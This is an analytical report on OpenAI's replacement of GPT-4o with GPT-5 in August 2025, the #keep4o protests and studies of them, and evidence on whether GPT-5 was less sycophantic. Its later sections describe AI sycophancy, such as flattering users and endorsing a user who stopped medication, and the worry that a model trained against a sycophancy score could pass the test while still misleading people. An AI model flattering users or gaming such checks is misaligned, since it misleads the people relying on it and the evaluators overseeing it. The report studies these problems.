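Most of the published complaints come from Reddit, where nearly 5,000 users joined one thread, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. That is a large thread but a tiny share of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, so the complaints show what upset people but not how many users were upset. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the Reddit comments showed how polarised people were, since some loved GPT-4o and others felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the passion "recalibrated me a bit".

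The most striking complaints were about companionship. Daring Fireball reprints several that the news site The Verge had collected. One person wrote that GPT-4o had been like a best friend and that losing it felt like a death. Another, from a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI, said they were afraid to talk to GPT-5 because it felt like cheating on a partner. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and called the GPT-5 launch a "bait-and-switch".

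Some of this grief was for models other than GPT-4o. One of the saddest posts, from someone who had lost their "only friend" overnight, was about GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI had introduced in February as more natural to talk to. Platformer mentions people who had grown fond of o3, a reasoning model, and reports that about 200 people had gathered in San Francisco on 2 August for a mock funeral for Claude 3, one of Anthropic's models. People can evidently become attached to models that aren't particularly known for flattery. Anthropic had also given two months' notice, so a warning doesn't prevent mourning, though it gives people time to prepare.

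Other subscribers objected that the change disrupted their work. In The Verge, one described using GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing. Daring Fireball had little patience with the grief over GPT-4o but thought this complaint was fair. The emotional and practical losses also overlapped, since a chatbot's tone affects how useful it is for writing fiction. A Reddit user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and said that the change affected their ability to work.

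The Decoder reported that Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 100 messages every three hours and could choose GPT-5 Thinking for 200 messages a week. People also complained that these limits were stricter than the old ones. Altman largely conceded this when he promised that the limits for every class of model would soon be "higher than they were before GPT-5".

Only some of these complaints required OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. It could fix the router and raise the limits while keeping GPT-5 as the only choice, and it could have satisfied many people with broken workflows by restoring o3. The case for GPT-4o in particular came from people who liked its manner, whether for company or for creative work. OpenAI cited both reasons in January 2026, saying that a "subset" of its Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

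### Did subscribers cancel?

Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but nobody has published a count. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) mentions cancellations in its headline, but its evidence is that "others" in a Reddit thread had announced them. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, another news article from that week, more cautiously reports that some users "claimed to cancel" and that others were trying rival chatbots.

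The best-documented case is a subscriber who used each model for a different task and said on Reddit that they had cancelled Plus. It is unclear how a Plus subscriber could have used o3-pro, which was available only on the Pro and Team plans. They may have had access through an employer, or The Verge may have got the plan wrong. The discrepancy is minor, but the post is anonymous and little of it can be checked.

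OpenAI did not say how many subscribers it lost. Altman told reporters that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch, but that money comes from developers and does not show whether ChatGPT subscribers were leaving. OpenAI could presumably see its cancellation figures on 8 August, and they may have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence either way.

### The reversal

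Altman and his colleagues held a question-and-answer session about GPT-5 on Reddit on Friday 8 August, and complaints soon filled it. Shortly before noon in California he replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He wrote that OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it to decide how long to keep it. Willison recorded this promise within minutes on the Friday, although Platformer dates it to the Sunday.

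In a post on X that day, quoted by the NE Herald, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He also warned of a "severe capacity challenge" the following week, so OpenAI was agreeing to run an extra model when it expected to be short of computing power.

By 9 August, subscribers could turn on GPT-4o through a "show legacy models" setting. OpenAI had finished moving free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts to GPT-5 and had doubled the message limits for Plus and Team through the weekend.

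On the night of 10–11 August, Altman published a long post on X about users' attachment to AI models. He wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and added in brackets that suddenly removing old models "that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". This apology covers the suddenness and the broken workflows, but leaves open whether OpenAI had been wrong to take a companion away from people who had come to depend on one.

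In the rest of the post, Altman wrote that many people were using ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach. Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as 'Life Coach'* reports that he also warned about the small percentage of users who struggle to separate fiction from reality, and that he wanted to balance protecting them with respecting users' freedom.

Altman said OpenAI had been "closely tracking" users' attachment for about a year, so its surprise in August is rather odd. Perhaps the staff who studied attachment treated it as a risk to users, while the people planning the launch saw GPT-4o as an old product with a better replacement. Consistent with this, Altman later said the company had expected nearly everyone to welcome an upgrade and had not considered the parasocial relationships (one-sided bonds, like those of fans with celebrities) that some users had formed with GPT-4o.

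On 12 August OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model picker by default for all paid users. Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate [phase out] it, we will give plenty of notice", but didn't specify how much. The same day OpenAI made GPT-5's router optional by letting users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". It also raised the Plus allowance for GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week, fifteen times the launch limit.

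Turley also distinguished the removal from its timing. TechBriefly (2025) quotes him saying "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss", and reports that OpenAI would no longer remove older models without warning. The words "in the interim" suggest that he still expected OpenAI to retire GPT-4o eventually.

Altman repeated the admission at a dinner with reporters on 14 August. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said, according to Fortune (2025), which took the quote from The Verge. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, based partly on handwritten notes from a noisy restaurant, has almost the same wording. Altman added that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with the models. He gave no figure, but 0.1 per cent of weekly users would have been 700,000 people.

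### What came back

The table compares the list of retired models that Willison saved with OpenAI's release note of 12 August.

| Retired model | Where old chats reopened | Access on 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | All paid users, by default |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Paid users who switched on "Show additional models" |
| o4-mini | GPT-5 | Paid users who switched on the same setting |
| o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Paid users who switched on the same setting |
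| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Pro subscribers only |
| GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini-high | GPT-5 | Not mentioned |
| o3-pro | GPT-5 Pro | Not mentioned |

OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 for its most expensive individual plan because the model needed a lot of computing power. The reversal therefore didn't help the person who had lost their "only friend" if they were on Plus. Free users got none of the old models back, so those who missed GPT-4o had to pay to use it in ChatGPT. GPT-5 remained the default for everyone, and on 15 August OpenAI made it slightly warmer after users had found it too reserved.

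OpenAI didn't specify which version of GPT-4o it had restored. It was almost certainly the March version that had been running until 7 August, because OpenAI's list of model changes shows no new version after the April rollback. There is no sign of an unannounced change, though one is possible.

Al-Sibai's description of the model that users wanted back as "uniquely sycophantic" therefore suits the April update better.

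## Who protested, and what did they say they had lost?

People who protested against GPT-4o's removal said they had lost a companion, a way of working, and the freedom to choose which model they used. In posts under #keep4o, the hashtag that gave the Keep4o campaign its name, companionship came up much more often than work. Complaints about lost choice may have been the most common in the first week. Researchers know much less about who the protesters were, because the available studies count public posts, mostly on X, and don't record the writers' ages, jobs or subscription plans.

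### A companion, a way of working, a choice

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes people describing all three losses during the campaign's first week. Some had named the model and thought of it as an individual. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one person, who still had the same app but was now talking to a different model. Another wrote a farewell to "Hugh" and regretted not getting to say goodbye. Several people described the comfort GPT-4o had given them during depression or anxiety. People could miss the model without believing it had feelings, because talking to it had been part of their days.

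Other people had built their work around the model. They had learned its quirks and written prompts that suited it. A replacement that is better on average can still do worse with those prompts. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

Some users objected to losing the choice of model, regardless of which model was better. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

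Offering several models would satisfy someone who objects to having no choice, but someone who has lost a companion wants the old model back. The two losses can be hard to tell apart, though. The person with the creative business called GPT-4o a "partner", which could describe a useful tool or a relationship.

### The first week in English

Lai used X's official search tool to collect every public English-language post containing #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, which yielded 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all, drew up ten codes for the themes they found, and marked each post with every code that applied.

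Lai counted 402 posts (27%) that expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 192 (13%) that expressed dependence on it as a tool, and 93 (6.3%) that expressed both. Of the 1,482 posts, 59% received none of the ten codes. Many of these were presumably slogans or simple demands for the model's return, and some probably complained about lost choice, which Lai measured separately.

The 13% overstates how many posts were about work. Of the 192 posts, 143 were coded "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, understood and more confident because of the model. Only 55, or 3.7% of the full sample, mention productivity or automating tasks. Under this scheme, a person who wrote that GPT-4o had raised their self-esteem would count as depending on a tool.

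The attachment figure is uncertain too. Lai's list of codes puts "reverse tool perception", meaning that the user treats the model as more than a tool, under relationships. But 489 posts have that code, more than the 402 reported for the whole theme, so the published total must exclude it. Including it would raise the attachment share to at least 34%.

The coders also disagreed more than the headline reliability figure suggests. They gave the same answer about 95% of the time, but mostly by agreeing that rare codes did not apply. One coder found personal relevance in 9.6% of posts and the other in 4.3%. Lai states that a post counts only if both coders assigned the code, yet the published share for each of the ten codes matches the first coder's share. By the second coder's labels, dependence on GPT-4o as a tool would cover at most 7% of posts. Companionship would still rank higher, since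 the second coder gave one of its codes alone to 16.7%, but the exact percentages are much less secure than the ranking.

A few accounts also wrote a large part of the posts. Ten accounts produced 416 posts, slightly more than the 402 that Lai counted as expressing attachment, and one account posted 79 times. More than half of the accounts posted only once. The share of posts expressing a view therefore can't be read as the share of people who held it.

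Half of the posts had 440 views or fewer, and the median number of likes was 13. About 40% of the posts were replies, and 39% of those were addressed to Sam Altman, the person protesters thought could reverse the decision. Lai did not filter out automated accounts, so it is unclear how many of the 381 accounts belonged to individual people.

### Did losing the choice turn grief into a campaign?

Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into public protest. To test this, the study used three lists of computer-searchable phrases. The first scored how strongly a post described losing a choice, from 0 (no mention) to 1 ("without warning"), 2 ("can't choose") and 3 ("forced"). The second covered the language of rights, such as "democracy" and "consent", and the third covered grief and betrayal, such as "soul" and "goodbye".

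| | Rights language | Grief language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with no phrase about lost choice | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Posts with any such phrase | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Risk ratio | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.28 to 2.68 | 0.91 to 2.28 |

Posts about lost choice were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to use the language of rights. This figure is the risk ratio, one percentage divided by the other. Its confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, is entirely above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

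Lai concludes that posts about lost choice tended to include demands for rights but not grief. The evidence for the link with rights is stronger than the evidence against a link with grief. Grief language was also more common in posts about lost choice, and although that difference could be due to chance, the interval estimate includes a doubling. The intervals for rights and grief overlap so much that the study can't establish that the link with rights was stronger.

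Rights language appeared in 16 of the 31 posts (51.6%) that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of posts with milder wording or none. With so small a sample, a few posts by one person could change the first figure considerably, and Lai describes it as suggestive.

The phrase lists were also weak, catching only about a tenth of the posts that human coders had read as describing a loss of choice. The table's first row therefore includes hundreds of posts that complained about lost choice in words that weren't on the list. The lists also overlap, since "removed without consent" marks a loss of choice and "consent" marks a demand for rights. Lai meant to keep the lists separate, but some of the association may come from shared vocabulary.

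The human coding suggests, as the phrase lists do not, that many of the people who used the hashtag that week were angry about how OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as well as sad that it had gone. The published accuracy figures imply that the coders found some loss of choice in roughly 665 posts, or 45% of the total, including mild complaints about a sudden change. Explicit or coercive descriptions account for about 23%, close to the 27% for attachment.

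### Eight months of posts in 38 languages

Wu's study of the same hashtag is far larger, covering 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, so the study covers more than the August dispute. Unlike Lai, Wu excluded replies.

There were too many posts in too many languages to read easily, so Wu wrote detailed rules for sorting the posts and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, apply those rules. The model set aside 4,427 posts as too vague to interpret and sorted the other 57,419 by main theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and demands. It found an explicit reason in 22,879 of the sorted posts, or 40%. The table breaks these posts down by reason. A post could have two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

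| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Posts | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of a relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% |
| Style of conversation and quality of answers | 7,002 | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 6,691 | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a shared history of collaboration | 2,597 | 11.4% |
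| Other | 365 | 1.6% |

Relationships are the most common reason here too, but only by a small margin, and arguments about rights are nearly as common as praise for GPT-4o's conversation. Personalised support and collaboration, the category closest to work dependence, is much smaller. Of the posts in that category, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship, so people who valued GPT-4o's help with their projects often valued its company too. Rights was the major reason most often given alone, in about a third of the posts that mentioned it.

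Only about a fifth of the classified posts asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o. Slightly more asked the company to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. Others opposed changes to the model's behaviour while it was still available, and 3,563 posts objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake. Very few asked for money.

Only 1,331 posts, or 2.32% of those classified, were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another company's model or using GPT-4o through the API. Wu takes this to mean that the campaigners doubted any replacement would be good enough, which fits with 28% of the posts that gave reasons saying there was no equivalent.

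The 2.32% does not measure the share of users who looked elsewhere. Someone who had happily moved to a rival chatbot had little reason to keep posting #keep4o. Each post also counted toward only one main theme, so a post that attacked OpenAI and ended with a plan to switch could easily count as an attack on OpenAI.

Research also suggests that moving a companion elsewhere was an ordinary subject of conversation in Reddit forums for people with AI companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that members worked on ways to preserve their companions, and one wrote that some people had managed to transfer theirs to GPT-5. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) groups 156 threads under model experiences and moving between platforms.

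### How far to trust the machine's coding

Using GPT-4o mini to sort posts about GPT-4o looks awkward, but there is no evidence that it favoured GPT-4o. The more ordinary risk is that it put posts in the wrong category. Wu checked this only for the reasons people gave, using 200 posts. Five language models and one person, who had not helped write the rules, sorted the same posts independently.

Wu measured agreement mainly with kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa between the person and the majority of the five models was 0.80 for "no equivalent alternative", 0.62 for trust and relationships, and 0.52 for personalised support. That is reasonable agreement for short, emotional and sometimes sarcastic posts, but it isn't good enough to establish the order of the top five reasons, which lie within 12 percentage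 points of one another. The models' agreement with each other counts for less than their agreement with the person, because models can share the same mistakes.

Wu had not yet tested the sorting by theme or by demand in the same way, so neither the 2.32% nor the figures for what people demanded have a published check. The paper is a preprint, and Wu describes its reliability results as preliminary, with more human coders to follow. Its broad finding, that campaigners gave several kinds of reason and often combined them, doesn't depend on precise percentages.

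### Japanese and English reactions

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, before most users had GPT-4o back. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o", so the sample was not limited to people using the campaign's hashtag.

Naito and a version of GPT-5 separately sorted each post into one of six categories, with a kappa of 0.82, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Emotional attachment was the main category for 58 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 English posts (38%). English speakers were more likely to joke, insult OpenAI or criticise its conduct. In both languages, very few posts compared the models' performance.

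A gap of 40 percentage points is large even in a sample this small. Naito's rules may have widened it a little, because ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category and the posts with an unclear emotional tone were more often Japanese. But even if half of the 27 disputed posts were Japanese ones wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would still be about 60%.

The choice of posts is a bigger worry than the sorting. Naito doesn't explain how the 150 posts were selected from all those that matched the search, and two days of posts on one platform may have captured quite different communities in each language. English posts can also come from any country. Nearly a third of the English posts were sorted into "other", often because they were memes or in-jokes, though people sometimes joke about things that upset them.

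Naito explains the difference with a psychological theory that East Asian cultures encourage people to see themselves as connected to others, while Western cultures encourage them to see themselves as independent. The study didn't test this explanation and had no information on how the posters saw themselves, how long they had used ChatGPT or what they had used it for. The result would be the same if the Japanese posters had used GPT-4o for company more than the others did.

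Putting each post in a single category also hides overlaps. One Japanese user wrote, in Naito's translation, "I cried all morning" and then asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. That post counts as attachment, although it is also a request for choice.

### Complaints outside the campaign

People on a general ChatGPT forum had no need to support the campaign in order to post, which makes such forums a useful comparison. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Between 7 and 14 August 2025 it had 4,898 posts that passed their filters, at several times the usual daily rate. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label the posts by subject and found that 27.2% complained about GPT-5 in at least one of three ways:

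- 12.2% expressed frustration with or hatred of a version of the product.
- 11.3% objected to GPT-4o's removal and the loss of control.
- 7.6% reported lost or missing conversations, a grievance that the hashtag studies barely register.

At least 406 of these 1,332 complaints (30.5%) involved emotional support, companionship or grief. Most of the complaints had no emotional label. The emotional complaints made up about 8% of everything posted on the forum that week.

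Dai and colleagues also found little overlap between people who used ChatGPT as a companion and people who used it for something like therapy. Over three years, 2,665 users posted about companionship and 2,052 about therapy, but only 446 posted about both. Posts about companionship were much more likely to mention that the model had recently got worse, perhaps because people fond of a particular personality notice when it changes, while people who want advice about anxiety may get it from many models. The hashtag studies put both groups under attachment or trust.

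*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares Reddit discussions before and after model releases by several companies, using 668,063 posts from 20 forums. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. People complained of losing a familiar companion and of broken writing and coding workflows, though the study doesn't measure how common each complaint was. A release can also be received badly without anyone losing a companion. The share of negative posts rose by 16 points after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, mainly because so many people couldn't get it to work.

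The effect was more concentrated in companion forums. *Large Language Lovers* reports that posts about model changes jumped when GPT-5 came out, while posts sharing creative work fell. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that 16.7% of discussions were about coping with updates and loss, and that members wrote about it much as people write about bereavement.

The grief over GPT-4o was probably milder on average than the reaction to changes at Replika, a companion app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts from before and after Replika's makers removed its erotic roleplay feature. That change and the switch to GPT-5 both caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and were more likely to write that their companion's personality was completely gone. This makes sense, since people go to Replika for a companion, while many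 ChatGPT users wanted help with their work and some became attached along the way.

### Why the percentages don't match

The studies report very different shares for attachment or emotional involvement, and the main reason is that they are shares of different things.

| Study | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Lai | 27% | English #keep4o posts and replies, 6–14 August 2025 |
| Wu | 36.7% | #keep4o posts in any language that gave a reason, August 2025 to March 2026 |
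| Wu | 14.6% | All #keep4o posts that GPT-4o mini could classify, same period |
| Naito | 78% | Selected Japanese posts about GPT-4o, 8–9 August 2025 |
| Naito | 38% | Selected English posts about GPT-4o, 8–9 August 2025 |
| Dai and colleagues | 30.5% | Complaints about GPT-5 on one Reddit forum, 7–14 August 2025 |

Wu's two figures describe the same 8,403 posts. The share falls from 36.7% to 14.6% when the total includes posts that gave no reason. The other differences come from the platforms, dates and languages each study chose, and from how each defined attachment. Lai's 27% and Wu's 36.7% therefore don't show that protesters became more attached to GPT-4o over time.

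None of these figures estimates how many ordinary users were attached to the model, because people chose whether to post. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are attached to GPT-4o, and ten of them post under the hashtag, along with five of the other 980. A researcher would find attachment in 67% of the posters, although only 2% of users are attached. These numbers are invented, but the real hashtag must overrepresent attached users in a similar way, since its name is a request to keep the model. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to use the hashtag.

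Hashtag samples are good evidence of what campaigners wanted and how they argued for it. They show that some people felt real grief, others cared mainly about fairness or choice, and many felt a mix of these. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025, but that doesn't measure how many people cared, because most people never post about the software they use.

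Reddit has a similar problem, since its users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, as Dai and colleagues point out. They also cite a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. That figure is based on usage rather than public posts, so it doesn't depend on who chooses to speak up. But it measures the share of messages, not of people. Someone who sends ChatGPT 200 messages a month about spreadsheets and four about a divorce adds few emotional messages to the total, but might still miss GPT-4o because of those four.

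## Was GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and was that why GPT-4o was removed?

GPT-5 was probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o, although the best evidence comes from OpenAI, which had trained GPT-5 to do well on this measure. The evidence that OpenAI removed GPT-4o because of its sycophancy is much weaker. The company withdrew seven other models on the same day, presented the change as a simplification, and restored GPT-4o for paying customers within five days.

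### OpenAI's tests for sycophancy

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April, but it had one by August and published the results in a safety document, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on the day GPT-5 launched. The main comparison is between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT after 7 August.

OpenAI ran two tests. The first was offline, on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. A lower score means less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, 0.040. OpenAI doesn't explain the units, so 0.145 could be the share of sycophantic replies or an average grade for how bad the replies were.

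The second test used live conversations. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is better evidence than the offline score because it covers ordinary use, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. If one GPT-4o reply in 20 was sycophantic, a 69% fall would bring that to about one in 65, and regular users might well notice. Almost nobody would notice the same fall from one in 1,000.

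Both tests compared GPT-5 with "the most recent GPT-4o model". That was almost certainly the restored March version, so the improvement doesn't come from comparing GPT-5 with the withdrawn April update.

The bigger worry is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 against a measure of sycophancy and then reported that a measure of sycophancy had improved. The April update's A/B test had a similar flaw. During training, OpenAI had GPT-5 answer conversations like those of real users, scored each answer for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. This was a sensible response to April, when the company had rewarded approval without rewarding candour enough.

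OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method to train GPT-5 and to test it. If it did, and the method was good at spotting gushing praise but poor at spotting missing facts, the café owner from earlier might get a sober reply that calls her plan "sound" but still leaves out the wages. The new chatbot would then score better than the old one while misleading her just as badly. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5, but only a test that OpenAI hadn't trained against could rule it out.

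### Did GPT-5 reduce emotional reliance?

A model can avoid flattery and still encourage someone to rely on it too much, so emotional reliance needs its own test. OpenAI didn't have one when it launched GPT-5. It wrote in the system card that it was still researching emotional dependency, which was hard to measure partly because it seemed to be rare, and that it was asking clinicians for help with definitions.

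Nineteen days later, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 showed "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and reducing sycophancy. It also claimed that GPT-5 gave "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The post gives no data or method for these claims, and the 25% figure covers only emergencies, not sycophancy.

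OpenAI published its first scores for emotional reliance in October. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the GPT-5 of 15 August with an update of 3 October, using tests created after the August model came out. An automated grader checked whether each reply avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Share of replies that passed | GPT-4o | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
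|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | No score given | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | No score given | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August GPT-5, which OpenAI had praised for reducing reliance, failed about half of the emotional reliance cases. OpenAI had built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. More importantly, the table has no score for GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the August GPT-5 was an improvement.

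The same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) did include a comparison with GPT-4o, but only for the October model. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found that the October model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on emotional reliance, 39% fewer on severe mental health symptoms, and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. Human experts are an improvement on automated graders, but pairs of them agreed only 71–77% of the time. GPT-4o's users were not offered this model in August because it did not exist yet.

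These figures can't be combined to work out the August model's performance. Suppose GPT-4o gives 100 undesired answers about mental health. By the clinicians' count, the October model gives 61. OpenAI also estimates that the October model produced 65% fewer such answers in real traffic than the August model, so the August model would have given 61 ÷ 0.35, or about 174. But according to OpenAI's August post, it gave fewer than 75. The most likely explanation is that the measures use different conversations and different standards. OpenAI's claim about emotional reliance in August may well be true, but its published figures don't establish it.

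### Outside tests

Ten days after the rollback, a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, Steven Adler, posting as sjadler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, asked what a sycophancy test would have revealed if the company had run one. It would have depended heavily on which test. *Syco-bench*, an independent benchmark, has four:

- Does the model side with the user over a friend in an argument?
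- Does its position shift towards the user's?
- Does it prefer an idea when the user claims it as their own?
- Does it play along with delusional statements?

Models' scores differ substantially on each test, but a model that does badly on one test doesn't reliably do badly on the others. The benchmark's makers conclude that either the tests measure different kinds of sycophancy or some of them measure it poorly. Either way, OpenAI's single score could fall by two-thirds while some kinds of sycophancy barely changed.

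There was also outside evidence that GPT-4o was not unusual in being sycophantic. VentureBeat reported on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for "social sycophancy", the tendency to protect a user's self-image. The benchmark used requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It found sycophancy in GPT-4o and in all the Google and Anthropic models tested, so people who moved from GPT-4o to a rival in August 2025 did not necessarily escape it.

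*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) is the only study that directly tested the complaint many people made under #keep4o, that newer models had "lost their empathy". A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten user messages. The characters included someone grieving, a person trying to start a romance with the chatbot, and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Keeman and Keeman ran each script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

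| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were the same. Going by the p-value, the differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis and better at avoiding risky advice.

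The gaps between the models were larger in some conversations than the averages suggest. When the 17-year-old's early messages disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 because it missed the danger in two of its five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini did worse on the safety of its advice, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68. Keeman and Keeman describe this as a trade-off between a cautious model that misses emergencies and an alert one that sometimes says too much.

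The researchers' conclusion that the protesters misdiagnosed what they had lost goes too far. The researchers instructed every model to be "warm, helpful, and honest", which probably narrowed the difference in default manner that people had complained about. All three models also scored near the top of the scale for empathy, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The automated judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. A judge that rewards a reply for naming the user's feelings may miss what made people fond of GPT-4o.

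The study also didn't test the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the API versions of GPT-5 at launch were the reasoning models, so the "GPT-5-mini" it tested was a small reasoning model. ChatGPT's subscribers had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, a larger and faster model without a reasoning step.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's admirers remembered its best moments. GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-5-mini, and people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moments and its end. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it. o4-mini's empathy scores also varied even more than GPT-4o's, yet it attracted no devotees. They reply that few people chatted with o4-mini, which is fair but makes the theory hard to disprove.

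None of their six scores measures sycophancy, which matters because reducing sycophancy can cause a different failure. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark published more than a year after GPT-5's launch, tests for both flattery and failure to give validation that the user deserves. If the café owner's sums had been right, a reply that hunted for problems would fail. With an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the relevant scenarios. A prompt telling it to put accuracy first cut that to 3.1%, but its rate of failing to give deserved validation rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. With the accuracy prompt, all eight models in the study became less sycophantic but failed to give deserved validation more often.

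This makes the protesters' complaint more credible, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 became colder as a side effect of OpenAI's work against sycophancy, because a system prompt isn't training. OpenAI's system card reported a fall in unwarranted praise but not what happened to warranted praise, so a model that had lost some of both would have looked just as good. *FIGS* also found that 94% of the failures it recorded came after the model's first reply, so a test with one message per conversation would miss most of them.

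### Which GPT-4o did the researchers test?

OpenAI never released a fixed API version of the GPT-4o model that ChatGPT ran in 2025, which is a more basic difficulty for all outside research on GPT-4o. The latest fixed version in the API, as Wu points out, is from November 2024, before the March 2025 update that gave ChatGPT the model people campaigned for.

Until February 2026 researchers could get closer to the model in ChatGPT by using chatgpt-4o-latest, but it changed whenever ChatGPT's model did. Two teams using it a few months apart might have tested different models, and nobody outside the company can now repeat their work. Keeman and Keeman list their model only as "GPT-4o". If that was one of the fixed versions, their study compares GPT-5-mini with a model that predates the protests by more than eight months. They report that GPT-4o consistently advised users to talk to a doctor before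 stopping medication, very unlike the April update's reply to the man who had stopped taking his medication.

Having the right version wouldn't completely solve the problem. ChatGPT adds a system prompt and, for many people, a memory of earlier conversations, while a typical API test starts from nothing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same prompts to four companies' models through the chat interface and through the API, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. It tested newer models than GPT-4o, but there is no obvious reason why GPT-4o would be an exception. Researchers therefore couldn't fully recreate the GPT-4o that a long-time user with memory turned on was talking to.

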